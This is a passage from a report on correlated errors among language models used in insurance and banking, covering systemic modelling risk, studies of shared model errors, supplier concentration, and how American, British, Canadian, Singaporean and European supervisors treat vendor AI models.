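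Labelling claims by which of three queues they belong in is easy, but labelling for harder tasks can cost far more. Bowyer and colleagues cite 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced lawyers reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2m, or about $3,900 per contract. If the model writes summaries instead of choosing a queue, people also have to judge each new answer, because a computer can't just compare it with a label. Another model can do some of the judging, but IMDA advises having experts check a sample of its verdicts.

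A small broker with 1,000 claims a year cannot copy this programme because only about 50 of those claims are urgent. Even if the model sorts all 50 correctly, the true miss rate could be close to 6%. But one person can read the broker's 20 or so weekly claims in about an hour, so the broker could let the model suggest an order and draft replies while a person continues to read every claim on the day it arrives. To check whether the suggestions are good enough to save time, the broker could test the model on 100 past claims, which one handler could label in about ten hours, and rerun 50 of them after each update.

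Small firms could also pool their cases, if privacy law allows it and they use the same model, prompt and software. Ten brokers that each contributed 30 urgent claims would have the 300 they need for an upper limit of 1%. Each broker would still have to check that its own claims resemble the shared ones, because a broker that mainly insures farms would learn little from 270 claims about city flats.

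## Errors shared by users of the same model

Brokers that pool their test cases because they use the same model and prompt will also tend to make the same mistakes. Even if each broker validates the model properly and correctly concludes that its errors are rare enough, one hidden flaw can affect all of them at once. Insurers worried about this well before they used language models. In November 2015, the insurer Amlin and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute launched a white paper mainly about this problem, *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*. It had 30 academic and industry contributors, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015).

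### How sound use can lead to joint failure

The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party defined systemic risk as risk that comes from how the parts of a system interact, not from faults in the parts. Suppose ten insurers each use a good hurricane model with a 5% chance of containing a serious hidden flaw. If they use ten different models with independent flaws, there is a 40% chance that at least one insurer has a flawed model, but almost no chance that all ten do. If they share one model, there is a 5% chance that all ten have a flawed model, and otherwise none does. Each insurer faces the same 5% risk either way, so none of them would see the difference by examining its own position. But a market can absorb the failure of one insurer much more easily than the failure of ten after the same storm, especially if their reinsurers used that model too.

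The working party sorted the causes into modelling, organisational and behavioural risks. Modelling risks come from the data, the model and the way a company runs it. For example, if insurers leave out how a building was constructed, a model may fill in the local average, and all its users then misjudge the same kinds of building.

Organisational risks come from a company's own structure and from regulators, competitors and vendors. Vendors build models for the places where many customers do business, so risks that few companies insure stay poorly modelled for everyone. Even diversification can backfire, because insurers that all diversify in the same way end up with similar portfolios. The working party took this point from research on banks in the 2008 financial crisis and admitted that nobody had yet determined how far it applied to insurance.

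Behavioural risks arise because people independently make the same mistakes. An underwriter who rechecks an estimate only when it looks too high will correct errors that raise estimates but miss those that lower them. If most underwriters do this, the market's estimates end up too low.

Another behavioural risk is the "autopilot" problem. When software takes over a task, the people who used to do it become supervisors and get less practice and feedback. The working party compared two chief underwriting officers. One receives a quarterly report with an actuary's comments on its limitations. The other can call up the same figures every day, so the numbers are newer, but they come with no warning about when to distrust them.

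The white paper's main example is Air France flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009. The pilots had not been actively flying the plane, and they did not work out what was wrong before it crashed. Pilots trained before automation can rely on their old skills for a while, but their successors may never acquire them. Similarly, an insurer's last employees who can price hurricane cover without a model could retire. If competitors using the same model had also lost such employees, hardly anyone in the market would be able to notice a flaw in it.

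### The scorecard

The working party designed a scorecard to help a company see how much its modelling practices add to systemic risk. The company gives itself a mark from 0 to 5 on each of ten factors, multiplies each mark by a weight, adds up the results and divides by 5. The weights add up to 100, so the score runs from 0, the best, to 100, the worst. The three largest weights, 14 each, are for model diversity, the spread of insured risks and market competition. The autopilot factor has a weight of 10 and depends on how many of the model's key figures arrive too often for anyone to review.

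In the white paper's worked example, an imaginary insurer's score improves from 61.6 to 57.8 in a year. The largest improvement comes from new vendors entering the market, while the insurer's own business becomes less diversified. A company's score can therefore improve mainly because of what other companies do.

The working party had no statistics on past failures of this kind, so it based the scorecard's weights on expert opinion, simulations and a pilot experiment with underwriters. It advised against using the scorecard to compare or regulate companies, because they would learn to game it.

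The scorecard also has a gap that matters for AI, because it measures model diversity by how evenly a company relies on its models and doesn't consider whether they make the same mistakes. An insurer that relies equally on three models gets a perfect mark, even if the vendors fitted all three to the same few storms. The working party knew that such models have correlated errors, and it cited a 1986 experiment in which programmers working independently on the same task made similar errors in the same places.

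### What averaging several models achieves

Suppose n models estimate the same loss. Each model's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. The variance of the average of their estimates is then

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

The variance of the sum of the n errors is the total of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², and dividing it by n² gives the formula. Adding models shrinks the second term but does not change the first, r.

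If ten models' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging the models reduces the error variance to 0.6 + 0.4/10, or 64%, of one model's. With independent errors, it would fall to 10%. If each model is typically wrong by $20m, the average is typically wrong by $16m, compared with about $6m if the errors were independent. Adding a second model reduces the variance to 80%, and adding the next eight reduces it only to 64%.

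By the same calculation, n models with a correlation of r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent models. Ten models with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this measure to work by Kish in 1965.

The formula assumes that errors average out to zero over many cases. If every model leaves out the same kind of loss, as catastrophe models did before the Thai floods of 2011, averaging does not reduce the shortfall.

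### How alike language models' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another 12,032. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the first set, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second set, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between accurate models from different companies.

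The 60% figure does not show how often two models are wrong on the same question, so it is not a correlation of 0.6. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so high agreement alone is weak evidence that models share errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares models' agreement with what their accuracy alone would produce. Across the 130 models studied, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them.

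Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge whether 39 models had answered questions correctly. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67%, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%. A deployer that uses one model to grade another therefore needs to check some of the grades against known correct answers.

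Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured correlations that fit the formula directly. Their models had to choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs for which the researchers knew the right choice:

| Models | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth this many independent models | Accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
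| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three independent models with 92% accuracy would reach about 98% in a majority vote. GPT, Claude and Grok reached only 93.3%, so asking all three was hardly better than asking one. Adding the five small models to the six large ones doubled the independent evidence and made the vote slightly more accurate, but a vote among just the three most accurate models was still better. On a second set of questions, about safety, the vote of all eleven models scored 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for those three. A user therefore cannot choose the best group from correlation or accuracy alone.

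In other tasks, models shared even more of their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a user would not have known which one to believe.

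Using different models can still reduce shared errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model and 0.47 between models from different families. On a mathematics competition, groups of answers from different models were 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points more accurate than equally large groups from one model. A second vendor's model is usually a better check than a second run of the same model, but much weaker than an independent check.

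### From shared wrong answers to shared harm

Models may get the same questions wrong simply because those questions are hard. Suppose two models each answer 80 easy questions correctly and guess independently on 20 hard ones, with a 50% chance of getting each hard one right. On average, each model is 90% accurate, and both are wrong on five of the 100 questions. If their errors were independent across all 100, both would be wrong on only one on average.

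Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the kind of data that Kim and colleagues had used, but adjusted for how hard the questions were. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies, which makes the criticism more credible. But the method estimates difficulty from the models' own results, so a blind spot that all the models share can look like a hard question. When the researchers included only OpenAI's models, the correlation seemed to vanish, and it reappeared as they added other companies' models. They concluded that the data could not settle which explanation was right. Hossain and colleagues estimated difficulty from the small models' results instead, and the correlation between the large models barely changed.

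A second model won't catch the errors it shares with the first, whatever their cause, but the cause matters when an insurer chooses a remedy. Having a person review the claims may not help much if they are hard for everyone, but a person may see the mistake at once if it comes from an unusual weakness that the models share.

Test questions also differ from real use. Goel and colleagues acknowledged that people mostly use these models to write free text, which is harder to compare than multiple-choice answers. Deployers add their own prompts, documents and staff checks, which may make their results less alike. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied code that contestants submitted to the data science site Kaggle as AI assistants spread. The submissions became more alike in wording, but Burtch found no evidence that the contestants' approaches had converged.

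Shared errors can cause harm all at once or spread it over time. If a hurricane model is wrong, a single storm can cause unexpected losses for every insurer that used it. If ten insurers use a language model that misses 1% of urgent claims, the harm is spread over many separate cases and is unlikely to bankrupt any of the insurers. The danger is greater when a bad update or an outage affects all users at once, or when many organisations use the same model to judge the same person.

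Kim and colleagues simulated the second case with 20 models, 60 real CVs and 30 job descriptions. Each employer interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was about 20%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap does not measure wrongful rejections. But a good applicant whom one model scores too low cannot count on a higher score from the next employer's model.

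### Dependence on a few suppliers

Financial authorities distinguish dependence on the same suppliers from similar behaviour by different firms. *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Bank for International Settlements, lists them as separate risks. Having a second supplier reduces the risk of dependence much more than the risk of similar behaviour. If one vendor's service fails, an insurer can send its claims to another vendor's model, and the more alike the two models are, the less the results will change. But that similarity also makes the second model less useful for catching the first one's errors.

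Two vendors may fail together if both depend on the same cloud company. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, divided the generative AI supply chain into chips, cloud computing, training data, models and applications. According to the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), chips were the most concentrated layer, and a few global companies dominated cloud computing. Firms could reduce this dependence by using models they can download and run themselves. The FSB also warned that using too many suppliers can make a firm's systems hard to manage.

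The FSB says the market for foundation models also tends towards concentration, because a new developer must invest heavily in research, computing and data to compete. But in 2025 financial firms appeared to make limited use of generative AI for critical functions, so the failure of a model provider would probably have caused more inconvenience than financial instability. That may change as firms use generative AI for more important work.

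Central bankers' warnings became more urgent in 2026. In August Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about the risks of frontier AI (Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). He asked financial firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption that hits several firms at once or a shared technology, as Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*. In November the European Central Bank published research concluding that AI could expose firms to shared risks even if they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*. For example, the same fault could affect a bank that uses AI to check for fraud and an asset manager that uses it to pick shares.

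Authorities know less about whether AI is making firms act alike than about firms' suppliers. The FSB received 28 responses to its survey, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation, and few respondents collected data on such similarities.

### When a shared model is the better choice

A good model that everyone shares can be better than many poor ones. Suppose the shared model's error has a variance of 1, while ten insurers' own models each have an error variance of 4. An insurer using its own model typically makes errors twice as large as it would with the shared one. Some of these errors cancel out across the market, but if the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.6, the variance of the average error is 4 × 0.64, or 2.56. It falls below the shared model's variance only if the correlation is below about 0.17.

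The hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues partly supports this argument. Employers as a group hired the best applicants when each used the latest model from a different company, even though those models had more similar errors than models chosen at random. Among employers that used language models, those that all used the same randomly chosen model did worst. But applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they preferred when all employers used the same model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose.

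A shared algorithm can make everyone worse off even if it is better than every alternative each firm has. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this in 2021, according to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026). For example, if two employers rank applicants with the same algorithm, both may overlook a good applicant whom one of them might have found with its own method.

Sharing a model also helps users find rare faults. Suppose a fault affects one claim in 10,000, and staff recognise one in 50 of the cases. An insurer with 50,000 claims a year would notice it about once in ten years. A hundred such insurers would notice it about ten times a year, and one correction by the vendor would help them all. Users' examples helped Anthropic correct Claude Code in this way in 2026. But users have to send their reports to the same place, and the error has to be noticeable. People quickly report Thai characters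 in an English reply, but a plausible loss estimate that is 20% too low may go unreported.

### Preparing for a flaw in a major model

The working party wanted regulators to accept justified differences between insurers' estimates, so that companies would feel free to use different models. It warned that diversity would not solve every problem, and the measurements for language models support that warning. An insurer that already uses one leading model gains little independent evidence from another. A different kind of check may add more, even if it is less accurate. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of large and small models had an average correlation of only 0.07. People or a simple list of urgent words may also make different mistakes from a language model, but an insurer would have to test this on its own claims.

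The working party also recommended scenarios that do not use the model. Suppose an insurer covers $900m of property on one stretch of coast, and its model gives a 1-in-100 loss of $60m. The insurer can add up the $900m without storm frequencies or damage functions, and the total shows the board how much it could lose if the model is wrong. Similarly, an organization that uses a language model to sort claims can ask how many families would wait, and who would notice, if the model sorted every urgent claim wrongly for a week.

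The most ambitious proposal was to stress test the whole industry against a serious flaw in a major model. For example, a supervisor could tell all insurers to assume that the leading hurricane model understates losses by 30%, then add up how much capital they and their reinsurers would lack. No insurer can calculate the total shortfall alone, because it does not know who else relies on the model. RMS's 2011 update was an unplanned test of a similar kind.

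A test of how firms would handle a failure in a shared AI model should include errors that go unnoticed at first, as well as outages. For example, firms could assume that a vendor's model has given wrong answers in 5% of certain cases for the past two weeks, and that the vendor has only just found out. Each firm would have to identify the affected decisions, correct them and keep working without the model, while every other customer asked the same vendor for help. To plan such a test, a supervisor would need to know which firms use which models and for what, but the Financial Stability Board has described authorities' monitoring of AI as still at an early stage.

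## What bank and insurance supervisors ask of AI buyers

American bank supervisors have had written guidance on the models banks buy since 2011. In April 2026 they replaced it with a shorter text, in which they ask less of banks and leave out generative AI. Insurance supervisors have instead been asking for more. They had already dealt with catastrophe model vendors for two decades, and some in the United States now want AI vendors to register with them.

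### Vendor models in the 2011 and 2026 bank guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the older guidance in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve reference number. The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on models, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on banks' anti-money-laundering models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

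Under both texts, the principles that apply to a bank's own models also apply to the models it buys. IBM, which sells software for managing models, calls the two "directionally consistent" on this point. They differ in how much they ask for, particularly from the vendor:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental evidence | The bank should require the vendor to explain the design and intended use, and to provide test results and known limitations | The bank should understand the design, development data and performance, but may not receive the code, data or method |
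| Testing on the bank's own use | The bank validates its own use, with more sensitivity analysis and benchmarking if it cannot see the code | The bank or an outside party validates the product |
| Monitoring | The vendor monitors performance and tells its clients; the bank also checks the model against its own outcomes | The bank monitors the model and compares it with outcomes |
| Customisation | The bank documents and justifies its choices | The bank documents, justifies and evaluates its adjustments |
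| Losing the vendor | The bank keeps as much knowledge in-house as possible and has a contingency plan | Not mentioned |

The change on developmental evidence matters most when a bank negotiates a contract. Under SR 11-7, the bank could tell a vendor that supervisors expected the bank to obtain test results and a list of the model's weaknesses. Under SR 26-2, the bank should still understand the model, but the agencies place no expectations on the vendor and do not explain how the bank should do so if the vendor refuses to help.

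SR 11-7 offered sensitivity analysis as a partial way to check a vendor's model. The bank changes an input and watches the output, which it can do without seeing any code. Suppose a bank sends 1,000 old loan applications to a vendor's secret credit model, then sends them again with every income raised by 10%. If 60 rejected applicants are now accepted, the model is behaving as expected. If 15 accepted applicants are now rejected, the bank has reason to ask the vendor why, since a higher income should rarely count against anyone. SR 26-2 mentions benchmarking as a way to validate models in general, but not sensitivity analysis.

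The omission of guidance on losing the vendor is harder to understand. SR 11-7 asked banks to prepare for a vendor that closed down, ended the contract or stopped supporting the model. Separate guidance from 2023 on all outside suppliers still covers the end of a contract, but a bank with a good plan for replacing a supplier may have nobody who knows what the old model did.

SR 26-2 is also less demanding of the bank's own management. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the agencies substituted general principles for detailed board duties, a yearly policy review and a list of tasks for internal auditors. The agencies expect the new guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30bn in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models. They leave other smaller banks to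 their ordinary risk management.

### What a bank risks by ignoring the guidance

The agencies still call validation of vendor products an important part of managing model risk. They also state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from SR 26-2. Under rules the agencies adopted in 2021, examiners were already not supposed to criticise a bank for breaching guidance, because guidance is not law. The agencies now say so in the opening section of the text that bankers and examiners read.

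A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. Suppose a bank buys a model to estimate its mortgage losses and never tests it. An examiner cannot object that the bank failed to follow SR 26-2, but can object if the lack of testing has left the bank badly prepared for losses. The examiner has to show this from the facts of the particular bank, which takes more work than pointing to a missing report.

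Supporters say the change lets banks spend effort where it matters. OCC (2026) presented it as part of a wider effort to reduce unnecessary burden, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new approach as more flexible and based on principles. For example, a bank with 400 models, 40 of them important, needs 24,000 hours a year if it spends 60 hours on each. If it instead spends 300 hours on each important model and 20 on each of the others, it needs 19,200 hours, and the important models get five times as much attention. This works only if the bank correctly judges which models are important, but it has a financial reason to keep that list short.

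Six months earlier, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, had told the White House's science office that the old guidance called for banks to have strong governance, a full inventory of models, documentation, monitoring and procedures for vendor models, among other things. SR 26-2 keeps most of these, but as descriptions of sound practice or of what banks commonly do. The agencies write, for example, that keeping an inventory is "common industry practice".

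Others think examiners now have too little power. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks. The senator was concerned about supervision in general and cyberattacks that use AI, and SR 26-2 is only a small part of that dispute.

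### Why the agencies left out generative AI

The agencies say they excluded generative and agentic AI models from SR 26-2 because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Agentic AI can take actions, such as making a payment, as well as produce text. SR 26-2 does cover other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that predicts which borrowers will default.

Both versions define a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates. This would have caused problems anyway, because the definition covers a tool that produces credit scores but not one that summarizes customer complaints. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) argues that the risks of generative AI go beyond traditional model risk and that neither version addresses them properly.

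Suppose a bank uses a hosted language model to extract a small company's yearly profit from its accounts, then feeds that number into a statistical credit model. SR 26-2 covers the credit model but not the language model, even though both affect the same loan decision. If the language model misreads a $200,000 loss as a profit, even a perfectly validated credit model could approve a loan it should reject. A careful validator of the credit model would check its inputs and might find the mistake, but the guidance doesn't cover how to test the language model that produced them.

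Bankers have reacted differently to the exclusion. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that the agencies have left banks to sort out the risks of AI themselves. It cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, although few people used the technology at the start of that period. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that the technology may be moving too fast for definitive guidance, but points out that banks still have to deal with its risks.

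Stanley's reading fits the text. In the footnote that excludes generative AI, the agencies say a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool that SR 26-2 does not cover. Fair lending and consumer protection laws and the 2023 guidance on outside suppliers also apply, whatever software the bank uses.

General principles such as understanding a model's limits, testing it before use and giving critics the authority to change it would still apply to the next generation of models. Novelty is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, which might be out of date within a year, but a weaker reason to exclude generative AI from these principles. The agencies may have feared that examiners would apply the old validation methods too literally to systems that give different answers to the same question.

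### The request for information and the OCC's framework

In April the agencies promised to publish a request for information "in the near future", asking the public about model risk management in general and about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. On 9 July the consultancy CRA (2026) still described the request as planned, and there was no sign of it by early December. Its exact questions are unknown, and banks have had no formal opportunity to tell the agencies what they cannot find out from AI vendors.

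On 4 November, the OCC acted alone in announcing a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI (*Super Intelligence*, 2026). The title refers to AI in general, which federal agencies have called "super intelligence" since an executive order that autumn. The OCC wrote the framework (OCC, 2026) with the help of AI and meant it mainly for generative and agentic AI, which SR 26-2 leaves out.

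Its sixteen parts include vendor risk, testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge. The OCC suggests that examiners look first at what would happen if a system failed and how much it can do on its own. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. This extends the idea of materiality to include a system's power to act as well as its influence on decisions.

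According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may record what a system is for, what data it can access and when a person must step in, before first using the system and again after a material change. Its monitoring may cover rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. Some principles of model risk management "may be instructive", but a bank may adapt them to how often the system changes, how much its answers vary and how far it relies on outside models that a vendor continuously updates. An examiner could therefore reasonably ask a bank how it would detect a change in its hosted model.

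The OCC's framework uses the word "may" throughout, and the OCC says it creates no new expectations. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the document to assess themselves. A bank still has good reason to read what its examiner will be reading. But it cannot use the framework to press a vendor, as it could with SR 11-7, because the OCC has said that the framework requires nothing.

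State agencies, not the OCC, supervise about 79% of American banks, usually together with another federal agency. In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reported in September that the states' umbrella group had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. These may matter more than SR 26-2 to small banks, most of which fall below the $30bn threshold. State attorneys general wanted to go further. In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) wrote that the federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and that the attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

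### Vendors that withhold information from banks

The agencies have also proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on outside suppliers, which covers AI vendors like any other supplier. The three agencies and the credit union regulator published the proposal on 11 September, and Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) summarises it. They later extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December, as reported in Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

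Under the proposal, a bank could work with a supplier that has a short history, allows no visits or cannot share information the bank has asked for, if the bank decides that other factors compensate. The agencies had young financial technology companies in mind, but a vendor that keeps its training data secret would seem to qualify too. For a hosted language model, the best compensating factor would be the bank's own test results. The proposal does not require banks to rely on test results, so a bank could decide that the vendor's reputation is enough.

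The agencies would defer to a bank's reasonable judgement of the risk. They would no longer ask for an inventory of all suppliers, and they would drop the 2023 guidance's lists of points to consider when negotiating a contract or monitoring a supplier. They would also replace the category of "critical activities", which called for closer oversight, with "higher-risk" relationships. A relationship would be higher-risk if its disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of the law or was reasonably likely to cause the bank material financial harm. Because the test is about disruption, a bank applying it might not immediately think of a model that stays available but gives wrong answers for months.

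Two parts of the proposal could help AI buyers. First, banks would remain liable for what a supplier does when it performs regulated banking activities, so they could not shift the blame for a wrongful loan decision to a vendor. Second, the agencies would recognise joint arrangements, in which several banks assess suppliers together or rely on a body that sets standards. Small banks that use the same model could then share the cost of testing it and jointly press its vendor for answers.

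In May, several trade groups had jointly recommended changes after a roundtable of banks, former regulators and technology companies, including generative AI providers, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026). The companies that withhold information therefore took part in a discussion about how much of it banks should seek.

Regulators have been less patient with core service providers, the companies that run banks' basic account systems. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reported that regulators wanted to apply more oversight to these companies because they sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. Small banks have the same complaints about AI vendors, and supervisors willing to examine core providers directly could in principle examine AI vendors too.

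### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital with their own models. Its definition of a model includes systems with qualitative outputs, so a language model that sorts complaints can fall within it, though the statement does not single out foundation models. Under the statement, a bank should satisfy itself that a vendor's model has been through validation as strict as the bank's own, and should validate its own use of the model. If a foundation model's vendor refuses to show its tests, the bank cannot easily check the vendor's validation and has to rely on its own testing and on limits to how it uses the model.

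Canada's Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to both banks and insurers, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning, so it covers foundation models. It also covers vendors' models. The institution remains accountable for the risk, so it would have to count a vendor's refusal to explain a model as part of that risk when deciding how much control the model needs. A Canadian bank will therefore have to include a hosted language model in its risk framework, while an American bank can lawfully leave it out.

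In December 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore published observations from its review of how banks manage AI models. The observations cover generative AI and specifically address vendors that disclose too little. Banks can make up for the missing information with extra tests of their own, stronger contract terms and plans for a vendor that has an outage or withdraws support. In November 2025 the Authority proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and AI agents. Its approach is the closest of the three to what American supervisors asked of banks in SR 11-7, and it includes the contingency plan that SR 26-2 omits.

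### American insurance regulators and AI vendors

American states regulate insurance separately and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which each state can issue under its own name. About half had done so by late 2025. Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written programme for managing its AI systems, including generative AI, and be ready to show it to an examiner.

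The programme should also cover systems from outside vendors. The insurer should check a vendor before relying on it and seek contract terms that allow audits and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. It needs these terms only where they are appropriate and available. A large insurer may be able to get them from a small fraud-model vendor, but a small insurer using a hosted language model usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms and can truthfully report that no audit right was available.

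The NAIC set up a task force on third-party data and models in 2024 to get past this obstacle. Its draft framework would have vendors register with state regulators if insurers use their data or models for purposes such as pricing and underwriting. Regulators could then question vendors directly, which could save a lot of work. If 200 insurers buy the same pricing model and each spends 40 hours asking the vendor about it, they spend 8,000 hours in total and may get 200 slightly different answers. A regulator could collect one set of answers and keep it up to date.

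Registration would be a much weaker check than Florida's review of hurricane models. It would give regulators the name of a model's supplier and someone to call, but no evidence that the model works. It would also work better for specialised insurance vendors than for the developer of a general language model, which might not know that an insurer has built a pricing tool on its product.

Insurers and vendors have objected to parts of the plan. They want strong protection for trade secrets, which was also the hardest problem in Florida, and they argue that regulators already hold insurers responsible for whatever they buy. The second objection is less convincing because insurers often cannot get the information they need. When the NAIC asked in 2025 whether it should write a model law on AI, the main trade groups answered that it was too early and that states should first see how the bulletin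 worked. Any framework or model law applies only in states that adopt it, so insurers will probably face different rules in different states for some years.

The NAIC is also developing an evaluation tool, a set of questionnaires for examiners. The first part of the July 2025 draft covers how many AI systems an insurer uses and for what, and the others cover its governance, its high-risk systems and the data behind them. Twelve states agreed to test the tool in 2026. Insurers complained about the amount of work, the overlap with existing examinations and the confidentiality of their answers. These are fair concerns for an insurer that operates in 40 states. But the first part would produce a record of which companies use AI for which decisions, and financial authorities mostly lack such a record. If it also included the underlying foundation model, regulators could see how many insurers a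 single faulty update would affect.

### EIOPA's opinion on AI

In Europe, EIOPA published an opinion for national supervisors on AI governance and risk management in August 2025. The opinion concentrates on uses of AI that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk. The Act classes pricing and risk assessment for individuals' life and health insurance as high-risk, so the opinion covers most other insurance uses, such as motor pricing, claims handling and fraud detection.

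EIOPA explained how existing insurance law, including Solvency II, applies when an insurer uses AI, but created no new legal duties. The insurer should first assess how much harm a system could do, then choose measures in proportion to that harm. These include checks on data, records of how the system works, explanations suited to the people who need them, human oversight, and tests of accuracy and robustness. The claims-sorting system in the earlier example would need most of these measures.

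An insurer remains responsible for an AI system that it buys. If a vendor's intellectual property rights prevent the insurer from getting full information, EIOPA expects the insurer to compensate through contract terms, audits or its own testing. This is less strict than EIOPA's position in 2012, when an insurer that could not get details from its vendor risked losing approval for its internal model. An insurer does not need approval to start using a chatbot or a claims model, so both the insurer and EIOPA have less leverage over the vendor.

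During the consultation, European insurers worried that the opinion would add more expectations on top of the AI Act and the rules they already followed. EIOPA in effect replied by stressing proportionality and existing law. It also said it would review how national supervisors were applying the opinion two years after publication, so its first systematic evidence should come after August 2027.

### What firms and examiners do in practice

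Supervisors know more about how many firms use AI than about how well firms test it. In NAIC surveys between 2022 and 2025, 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers were using AI or planned to, and 84% of health insurers were using it. These figures don't measure how many insurers had tested a vendor's model on their own customers.

British supervisors expect more validation of bought models than SR 26-2 does, yet most respondents to a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority still relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Not all of those firms are banks within the scope of SS1/23, but the result suggests that many firms may be unable to validate a vendor's model to their own standard even when a supervisor asks them to.

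The best evidence on US supervisors comes from press reports about examinations. In June, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October three top regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced models. They asked whether banks used Chinese technology, whether they used AI agents to defend against cyberattacks, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from disruption.

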